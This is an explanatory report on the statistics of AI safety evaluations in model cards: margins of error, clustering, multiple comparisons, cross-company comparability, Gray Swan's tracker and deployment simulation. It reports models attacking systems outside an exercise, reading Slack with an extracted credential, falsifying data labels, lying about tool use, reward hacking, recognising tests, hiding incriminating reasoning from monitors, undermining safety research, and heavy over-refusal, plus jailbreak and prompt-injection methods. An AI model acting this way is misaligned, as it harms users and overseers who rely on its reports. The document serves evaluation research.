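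The common shortcut of checking whether two intervals overlap misses some real differences. In the same card, Claude Fable 5's harmless response rate is 96.94% (± 0.21) and Claude Sonnet 5's is 96.65% (± 0.15). The intervals overlap between 96.73% and 96.80%, but the difference is 0.29 points (± 0.26), which excludes zero.

### Two models on the same tasks

Giving both models identical tasks removes one source of chance, because neither gets an easier set. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn for the same past coding tasks from its own staff, and used an automated monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. At severity 3 or above, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, OpenAI counted 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks.

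If the models were equally prone to such behaviour, each of the 107 flags would be equally likely to come from either model. A split at least this uneven would then happen by chance about once in 4,000 tests. The estimated reduction is 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%. These calculations treat the monitor's verdicts as correct and the flags as independent of one another.

OpenAI later repeated the comparison with GPT-6 Sol, which received 42 flags against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 50,319 tasks. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a difference at least this large would occur in about one test in 37. The reduction is 36%, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 57%. This is much weaker evidence of improvement than OpenAI had for Astra, although the two tests were almost the same size.

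### Scores near 0% and 100%

The simple formula works badly for scores near 0% or 100%, where most safety scores now lie. For Opus 4.1's over-refusal rate of 0.08% ± 0.09, the interval would run from −0.01% to 0.17%, but a refusal rate can't be negative. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist for authors that warns against symmetric error bars for this reason.

When a score is exactly 0% or 100%, p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin of error is also zero. That would imply complete certainty even after ten prompts. Anthropic gives no margin for Opus 5's 100.00% on harmful child-safety requests, though it gives one for Sonnet 5's 99.95%.

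The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident, and counted the runs in which the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The simple interval runs from −0.15% to 0.95%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.11% to 1.45%. The Wilson interval extends further above the measured rate than below it because two failures in 500 runs are more likely if the true rate is 1.2% than if it is close to zero.

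### What zero failures prove

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

In the browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode on, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios. The 95% upper bound on the rate of broken scenarios is 3/129, or about 2.3%. If the true rate were one in 50, attackers would still fail in all 129 about 7% of the time.

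For child safety, the margin of error beside Sonnet 5's score of 99.95% suggests a test of roughly 7,700 replies. If Opus 5's score of 100% was based on the same number of replies, and all were independent, it would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.04%.

Both bounds apply only to more trials of the same kind. The calculation treats the test's scenarios as a random sample from a larger pool and estimates the failure rate in that pool. The pool excludes attacks that nobody has invented yet and known methods that the testers chose not to use. Running more trials narrows the interval, but the estimate still doesn't cover those attacks.

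A confidence interval, however narrow, doesn't show how a model would behave in a different test, as Astra's results on staying within its task illustrate. OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer, which required breaking into a system outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, when the instructions said nothing about internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%.

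OpenAI cautions that its result of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test used only two planted services. AISI's result is also uncertain because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's actions.

### Many attempts on few scenarios

The formulas above assume that every trial is independent. Trials that share a scenario, a prompt or a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. If each cluster contains m trials, and ρ measures how alike trials in the same cluster are (0 for no more alike than any others, 1 for identical), then

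effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Anthropic generated 1,160 conversations for its behavioural audit of Opus 4.1, four from each of 290 starting instructions. If conversations with the same instruction always turned out alike, they would provide as much evidence as 290 independent conversations. If the correlation between them (ρ) were 0.5, they would provide as much as 464, and the correct margin of error would be about 1.6 times as wide as the simple formula gives, because that formula treats all 1,160 as independent.

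Even a small correlation matters when the clusters are large. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, attackers made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and all 15 or so successes came in one scenario. That pattern corresponds to a ρ of about 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, this correlation reduces the effective number of trials from 2,800 to fewer than 200. The simple margin of error on the 0.54% success rate is 0.27 percentage points. Allowing for clustering raises it to about one point, though this is a rough estimate because there are only 14 scenarios.

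The bound for zero failures also depends on whether repeated attempts are counted separately. The browser test of Opus 5 allowed ten attempts per scenario, so a developer could divide 3 by 1,290 attempts and claim a bound of 0.23%. That bound would apply to success on a single attempt, and it would hold only if ten attempts at one scenario were as informative as one attempt at each of ten scenarios. The 2.3% bound avoids this assumption by counting each of the 129 scenarios once.

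Translations of the same request can form clusters too. Anthropic runs its single-request tests in seven languages and, for tests without a system prompt, combines results with thinking on and off. If the 7,700 child-safety replies came from 550 requests, each translated into seven languages and sent in both modes, there might be as few as 550 independent trials. The upper bound would then rise from 0.04% to about 0.5%.

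Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times on one simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs, in which the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. That result puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate for that task with those prompts, but it is very little evidence about other tasks. Apollo doesn't treat its low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either, because it had only three days for testing and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

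### "Not statistically significant"

A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference that isn't significant may still be real if the test was too small to detect it. This could be true of the drop OpenAI reported in Astra's score on hateful content in image tests, which wasn't significant.

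In OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.6% on hateful content in image tests, compared with 99.2% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of unsafe replies rose by three-quarters, from 0.8% to 1.4%, but OpenAI calls the two models on par because the difference isn't statistically significant. If the prompts were independent, each model would have to answer about 2,300 of them for a gap of that size to be significant.

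Much larger changes can also be statistically insignificant. In the tests for users under 18, the score on eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, but OpenAI says it observed no significant differences in that group of tests. A 17-point gap would normally be significant with about 50 prompts per model. The test may have been smaller than that, many of the prompts may have been closely related, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter rule. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI calls a smaller change, a fall from 96.7% to 90.1%, significant. Both findings can be correct because the tests may differ greatly in size. The card doesn't give the number of prompts or conversations in either test. A confidence interval for each difference would show how large a change the test could have missed.

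### Twenty categories, one false alarm

A 5% threshold produces a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 on average when nothing has changed. Model cards often contain that many comparisons. If a developer tests two equally safe models in 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A reader who looks through the table for the worst result will then find a decline, or an improvement, that doesn't exist.

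OpenAI's August card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor in 21 safety categories and reports significant declines in three: gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm conversations. If the models were equally safe and OpenAI used a 5% threshold, each category would have a 2.5% chance of showing a false decline, since half of the false alarms would be improvements. That gives about 0.5 false declines across the 21 categories, and three or more would occur only about 1.5% of the time. At least one of the declines is therefore probably real, though we can't tell which from the count alone. OpenAI adds that it saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies in its online experiments.

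Developers can reduce false alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 comparisons, each difference would have to be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. Astra's reduction in severe flags would still meet that threshold easily, but GPT-6 Sol's would not. A difference then has to be about 1.5 times as large to count, so the developer will miss more real declines. In safety testing, a missed decline may do more damage than a false alarm. It is often better to keep the 5% threshold as a first screen and use new prompts to retest any category that shows a significant decline. A false alarm will usually disappear, while a real decline will usually show up again if the second test is large enough.

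### Which cards print the uncertainty?

Since Miller's paper, researchers have extended the method to other sources of error. Lee and colleagues, for example, proposed a correction for grader mistakes with a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the grader. The checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* calls for error bars or significance tests for the main claims, along with an explanation of how they were calculated and which sources of variation they include.

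Model cards follow this advice unevenly. Three cards published between July and September 2026 differ as follows:

| Card | Confidence intervals or margins | Sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | For harmful and harmless requests, except most scores of exactly 0% or 100% | For prompt-injection tests, but not for harmful and harmless requests |
| GPT-5.6 updates, August | None in the safety tables | None in the safety tables |
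| GPT-6 Astra, September | For the static jailbreak tests | For the simulation with staff coding tasks and several outside tests |

Two of the three cards give both kinds of information, but mostly for different tests. The August card gives neither in its safety tables and only states which differences are significant.

An interval without a sample size is still useful, because a reader can work backwards:

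n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / margin²

Opus 5's harmless response rate of 96.34% (± 0.16) implies a sample of about 53,000 replies, assuming that Anthropic used the simple formula and treated the replies as independent. A sample size without an interval is at least as useful, since the reader can calculate the interval from the score and the sample size.

Readers need to know how many prompts were tested to judge whether chance could explain a difference between two percentages. In an appendix to Astra's card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 95.7% on cybersecurity conversations from real use, down from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes such declines as modest. Unsafe replies rose from 1.7% to 4.3%, about two and a half times as many. Chance could explain the change if OpenAI used 300 independent prompts, but the decline is almost certainly real if it used 3,000.

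## Can the figures be compared between versions and between companies?

A margin of error accounts for chance, but two scores can also differ because they come from different tests. A comparison between two models is fair if both get the same prompts, settings, number of attempts and grader. Developers usually meet this standard when they put a new model and its predecessor in the same table, but scores from two different cards seldom meet it, even when one company published both.

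### Scores from an earlier card

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards that are missing from the new tables are generally not comparable with the new results, because its policies, graders, datasets and tests change over time. A test can change and keep its name. The cards for GPT-5.2 and Astra both report "Production Benchmarks", but for GPT-5.2 OpenAI checked whether the model's output broke company policy, while for Astra it checked the model's response and its actions. A model that takes a harmful action and then writes an acceptable message might pass the GPT-5.2 test and fail the Astra one.

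The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI's comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Its *Deployment safety* page, which lists its model cards, includes two documents about updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, within six weeks of the company's first safety results for that model.

A new model can look better or worse depending on which version of the older model it is compared with. On violent illicit behaviour, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored better than the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant but not better than the June update. The June update is the right baseline for a user deciding whether to switch, while the launch version gives a better idea of progress between generations.

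Changing the scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. HealthBench, a test of health advice, tends to give long answers higher scores because they have more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore reports both length-adjusted and unadjusted scores.

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Before the length adjustment | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| After the length adjustment | 56.5 | 57.0 |

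GPT-5.5 does better under the old rule, but GPT-5.6 Sol does better under the new one. OpenAI reports scores under both rules, so a reader with an older, unadjusted result can still compare it with the matching score.

Astra's card also changed after publication in ways that affect comparisons. Six days after the release, OpenAI removed a chart comparing two measures of how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. Later in September it updated some of its alignment tests, which look for models that deceive users or ignore restrictions, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The card now contains two sets of results for Astra, which makes it awkward to quote but lets readers compare the old tests with the new ones.

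### What readers lose when a test disappears

OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. Even a saturated test can reveal a decline, as OpenAI's jailbreak test did with GPT-5.2 Instant. If a future model became worse at resisting the attacks in the retired tests, its card would show the decline only if the newer tests included similar attacks. A developer could avoid missing such declines by continuing to run old tests and reporting them briefly unless a score falls.

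When a developer replaces a test, readers also need at least one older model's score on the replacement. Suppose a company releases models A, B and C, and publishes these rates of unsafe replies:

| | Old test | New, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | Not run |
| Model B | 5% | 30% |
| Model C | Not run | 15% |

Without B's result on the new test, C's 15% would look worse than A's 10%. With it, readers can see that C's rate is half of B's on the new test, just as B's was half of A's on the old one. C's rate on the old test would be a quarter of A's only if C improved on B by the same proportion there. If C's developer concentrated on the kinds of request in the new test, C might still fail on 8% of the old one.

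A test made of one model's failures favours the next model, so a company that keeps replacing its tests can report an improvement with every release without making progress. Suppose model A fails mainly on requests disguised as fiction, and model B mainly on requests in other languages. B will beat A on a test of A's failures, and model C will beat B on a test of B's. But C may fail on requests disguised as fiction again, which only the first test would detect. To rule this out, the company has to run C on both tests.

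OpenAI itself has sometimes compared scores from different model cards. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on jailbreaks, OpenAI noted that it still did better than GPT-5 Instant, whose score it took from the GPT-5.1 card. That comparison is sound only if OpenAI used the same jailbreaks and the same grader both times.

Rerunning an identical test doesn't give a fair comparison if the newer model behaves differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, though the two scored similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that similar scores indicate that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone can't establish that, but the difference in awareness makes them weaker evidence that the models are equally safe.

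### When are two attack success rates comparable?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker achieves a goal. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and conditions such as access to the model and the number of tries.

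The researchers argue that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. "Conceptual coherence" means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. "Measurement validity" means that each test measures its probability accurately. The researchers liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't make the comparison meaningful.

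Their main example comes from a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2, an older model from Meta. For the new method, the experimenters generated 392 replies to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 settings) and chose the one that looked most harmful. For the established method, they generated one reply. Even if each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent replies was harmful. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't establish that the new method is better.

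Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that experiment to separate the effect of the settings from that of the retries. With one try per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the settings made the model's replies more random, because the randomness spread the successes over more requests. As with prompt injection, this spread makes retries more useful to an attacker even if the average success rate for one try stays the same.

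They also tested how much disguising a request adds to simply repeating it. They took 160 requests from a large study of jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama 2 up to 50 times without any disguise, with the model's output set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one reply that counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% with about the same number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a test of a jailbreak should include the undisguised request with an equal number of attempts.

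Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were not harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. A model that answered all ten would appear completely unsafe in that category. A company that writes its prompts more carefully could report a much lower rate for the same model.

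Grader errors can make two models look different even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In one of the paper's examples, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The researchers cite a real case in which graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They recommend publishing the grader's accuracy for each model separately.

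A single exercise can produce very different attack success rates, so two companies could report very different figures for equally vulnerable models. In a 2025 competition that Gray Swan organised, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The article also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must use a different count or weighting. On a set of attacks selected from the competition, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of cases after one attempt and in nearly all cases after ten.

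Chouldechova and colleagues criticize using counts of successful attacks to rank models or methods. Their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that looks for weaknesses without trying to measure how common they are, because one working jailbreak proves that the model can fail, however the attackers found it.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed safety figures, but they built their tests differently. The table compares Astra's card with Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and, for jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5.

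| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Safe completion rate on difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly | Harmless response rate on single requests in seven languages, and results for longer conversations |
| Harmless requests | A chart of helpfulness, which also takes needless caveats into account | Over-refusal rate with a margin of error |
| Jailbreaks | Share refused from a fixed set, and success in resisting attackers for each number of attempts | Results from several groups of testers, most with hours, days or attempts |
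| Prompt injection, Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts, Astra with safeguards enabled | 1,130 attacks, up to 15 attempts, Claude without extra safeguards |

A reader can't use any row to rank the two companies. If Astra scored 95% on OpenAI's difficult conversations, Opus 5's 96.34% on Anthropic's single requests wouldn't show that Opus 5 is safer, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that cause trouble. The prompt-injection row comes closest to a common test, but the attacks and safeguards differ.

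Developers can also report results only as changes from their own earlier models, as Google did when it claimed major improvements in content safety for Gemma 4. These claims are even harder to compare because, like GPT-4's 82%, they leave out the starting rate. A company that halved its rate of unsafe replies may still have a less safe model than a rival that cut its rate by a tenth.

### Testing each other's models

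Companies can get around these differences by running their tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. OpenAI says each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

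Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason before answering, was better aligned than its own models. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with requests about terrorism, biological weapons and drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed complex instructions well but were more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than its own.

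The Claude models would rank above OpenAI's on factual accuracy if only false statements were counted, but below them if only useful answers were. Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests, which kept it from making false statements but made it less useful. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements.

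A company's tests may still favor its own models, even when it runs them in good faith. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. The companies had also relaxed some of their safety filters for the exercise, so the results didn't describe the products people were using. And OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time it published its findings in August 2025, so the comparison was already partly out of date.

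### Gray Swan's tracker

An outside organisation can give every company's models the same test. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests covering prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, data protection and other subjects. News reports of the launch included these prompt-injection results, which show how often attackers succeeded within 15 attacks:

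| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The Kimi result comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and iAfrica reports the other three. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to come from small differences in grading. But the two Gemini models differ by only 0.2 points, and a reader would need the number of scenarios and a margin of error to rank one above the other.

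Gray Swan found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection than closed ones. Similarly, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had earlier found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more vulnerable to such attacks than leading American models. However, a closed model may come with safeguards that run on its developer's servers, while a downloaded model has only what it learned in training and whatever safeguards its new host adds. Testing both in their usual form is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show which developer's safety training works better.

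The tracker also doesn't produce one ranking of companies. It includes a test of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google therefore has the best results in the prompt-injection reports and the worst in the reward-hacking reports, though for different models. On FAR.AI's jailbreak leaderboard in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse than the leading Claude and GPT models.

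The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. If each has equal weight, a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points to its rate. One such scenario could account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for a rate above 50%.

Even results from a common test should be published with a date and a list of the model versions tested. Gray Swan's announcement gives reward-hacking rates "between 0.7% and 9.5%" for a group of OpenAI and Anthropic models that includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The news reports put GPT-6.2 Astra lowest, at 0.8%. The two accounts can't both be right about the same set of results unless they rounded differently. Gray Swan may have added models or updated the scores between the two. It plans to add more tests and models, so its tracker will eventually have the same problem of replaced tests as the developers' cards.

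### How independent is the tracker?

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, has full editorial control over the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also lets others examine and reuse the results. These are advantages over a developer's own model card.

But Gray Swan also sells private tests to the companies it ranks. It offers to compare a developer's model with rival models and with other versions of the same model, according to its page for these customers, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. In October 2026, Gray Swan and leading AI labs jointly offered the prize money for a red-teaming challenge, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Editorial control over the tracker protects its findings from direct interference, but a company that depends on AI developers for business still has a reason not to offend them.

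Nvidia's role raises a similar question, because Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia and also ranks Nvidia's models. The prompt-injection test seems to be one of the other five, and Nvidia's Nemotron had the highest attack success rate in the reports on that test. This is some evidence against favouritism towards Nvidia, but it doesn't show how Nvidia's models do on the tests the company helped develop.

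Familiarity with the attacks may be a bigger concern than bias in the scoring. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, share the attacks on each model with the lab that developed it. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train against the kind of attack that Gray Swan collects. A developer that works closely with Gray Swan could therefore score better on the tracker than one that doesn't, even if their models would do equally well against attackers who use different methods.

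Readers can check for this by comparing the tracker with results from testers who don't share attacks with the developers. If the same models lead by similar margins there, familiarity with the attacks probably doesn't explain much of their lead. If the lead shrinks or disappears, the tracker may partly measure how well developers have prepared for Gray Swan's attacks.

### What happens when outsiders compare the cards themselves

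Researchers can also compare model cards instead of the models themselves. Simula examined Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal software, unpublished methods, very large amounts of computing or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at the other companies, but thought Anthropic disclosed more than they did about rival models and about test material that had leaked into training data.

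Simula's sharpest criticism concerns results that worsened between versions. AISI's tests found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks, and Simula also noted worse results on prompt injection and self-harm. Anthropic included these findings in its card, but Simula argues that it placed them beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A reader who compares only the summaries of the two companies' cards could miss declines that both disclose in full later on.

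Simula also objects to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying the user. This could mislead outside testers as well as users. Someone comparing two companies' models might attribute a low score to a lack of skill when the safeguard caused it.

### What laws and standards require

Reporting rules have made documentation more regular but haven't made the figures comparable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't prescribe a set of prompts, a grader or a number of attempts, or require developers to publish an over-refusal rate. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's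 law, similarly focuses on safety frameworks and severe harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories that develop the most capable models to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, and to report their tests and results to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. The AI Office could therefore compare companies more easily than the public can, but the code lets each company choose its own tests, so even the figures in the full reports may not be comparable.

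AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for testers' independence, access to the model and openness about their methods. These conditions help readers judge whether a developer could have influenced an outside result. But two evaluators could meet them and still report different success rates for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

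## Do the scores predict what happens after release?

An accurate score on a well-designed test can still be a poor guide to what happens once people use the model. Model cards mostly report how often a model fails on hard tests, which is different from how often it fails in ordinary use and how much harm its failures cause.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 million replies a day, and one in 100,000 breaks its developer's safety policy. A safe response rate of 99.999% sounds close to perfect, but it leaves 1,000 bad replies a day. Suppose also that 990 of them are insults and 10 give usable help with a serious crime. An update then halves the insults to 495 and doubles the criminal help to 20. The total falls from 1,000 to 515, so the safe response rate improves, although most people would consider the new version more dangerous. Roughly,

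expected harm = number of replies × sum over kinds of failure of (rate × average harm)

Developers can estimate the rates, but the average harm is much harder because it depends on who asked, whether they acted on the reply and whether they could easily have found the same help elsewhere.

### A hard test beside ordinary traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare the results in OpenAI's model cards with what the models did in use. The researchers work at OpenAI and analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they set the failure rates on the hard prompts in OpenAI's cards beside the rates that an automated grader found in real conversations. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4 Thinking:

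| Category | Unsafe replies on the hard test | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The harassment rate was more than 300 times as high on the test as in use. A gap is expected because OpenAI picks test prompts that earlier models handled badly. The ratio is about 60 for sexual content and 1,200 for violence, so readers can't estimate rates in use by dividing every score by the same number. GPT-5.4 failed more often on violence than on sexual content in the test, but in use its unsafe replies were eight times as likely to involve sexual content as violence.

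Even rare grader errors could distort the production rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would add 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than twice the rate for extremism.

A hard test could still be useful if its score rose and fell with the real rate. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard test predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test, so the score couldn't change. In another miss, test failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the rate in real conversations rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

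### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation. The developer takes a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, the developer can use the share of bad replies directly as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. The developer can also search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody had thought to test for.

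Agents are harder to simulate, because they act on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on past staff coding tasks for which it could recover both the conversation and the workspace. Each model wrote the final turn in the software that staff normally use. When either model called a tool, another model made up a plausible response, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to help it do so. A monitor then rated each turn for severity from 0 to 4.

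Severity 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 across more than 54,000 tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Neither model received any at severity 4. Flags at severity 1 or 2 also fell, from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

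At Astra's rate, about one task in 1,600 leads to a flag at severity 3. If staff ran 100,000 such tasks a day, there would be about 63 of these flags daily.

OpenAI says these results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for directly measuring safety for customers, because employees and customers use the model differently. Employees mostly want help with legitimate engineering work, so the simulation includes few of the fraudsters, teenagers or people in distress who use a public product, and it can't show how Astra would respond to them.

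Astra may have fewer flags than Sol partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. The monitor relies in part on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. As an invented example, suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. Sol's 73 flags would then correspond to about 81 real cases and Astra's 34 to about 57, a reduction of 30% instead of 53%. The real difference in detection rates may be much smaller, since many severe actions are obvious without the reasoning.

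The simulation also has to look real. A judge model asked to pick the original from a pair chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In an earlier study of about 120,000 staff coding sessions, which OpenAI used to make forecasts for GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues raised this figure from 11.6% to 49.5%. They did this by giving the model that imitated the tools more information, including the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses.

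### How accurate were the forecasts?

In GPT-5.4's model card, OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. After the release, Williams and colleagues measured 63. The prediction was reasonably good for such a rare event, although the previous model's rate of 56 would have been a better forecast.

The same pattern holds across the 13 cases where a rate changed substantially. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for the hard test. The simulation was less successful at estimating the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues compared its estimates for GPT-5.4 with a simple forecast that every kind of misbehaviour would be just as common as with GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average,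 a difference that chance could easily explain.

Assuming that a new model will behave like the previous one works well when little changes, but it can't predict a new problem. GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, so this assumption would have forecast the same rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 198 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 207.

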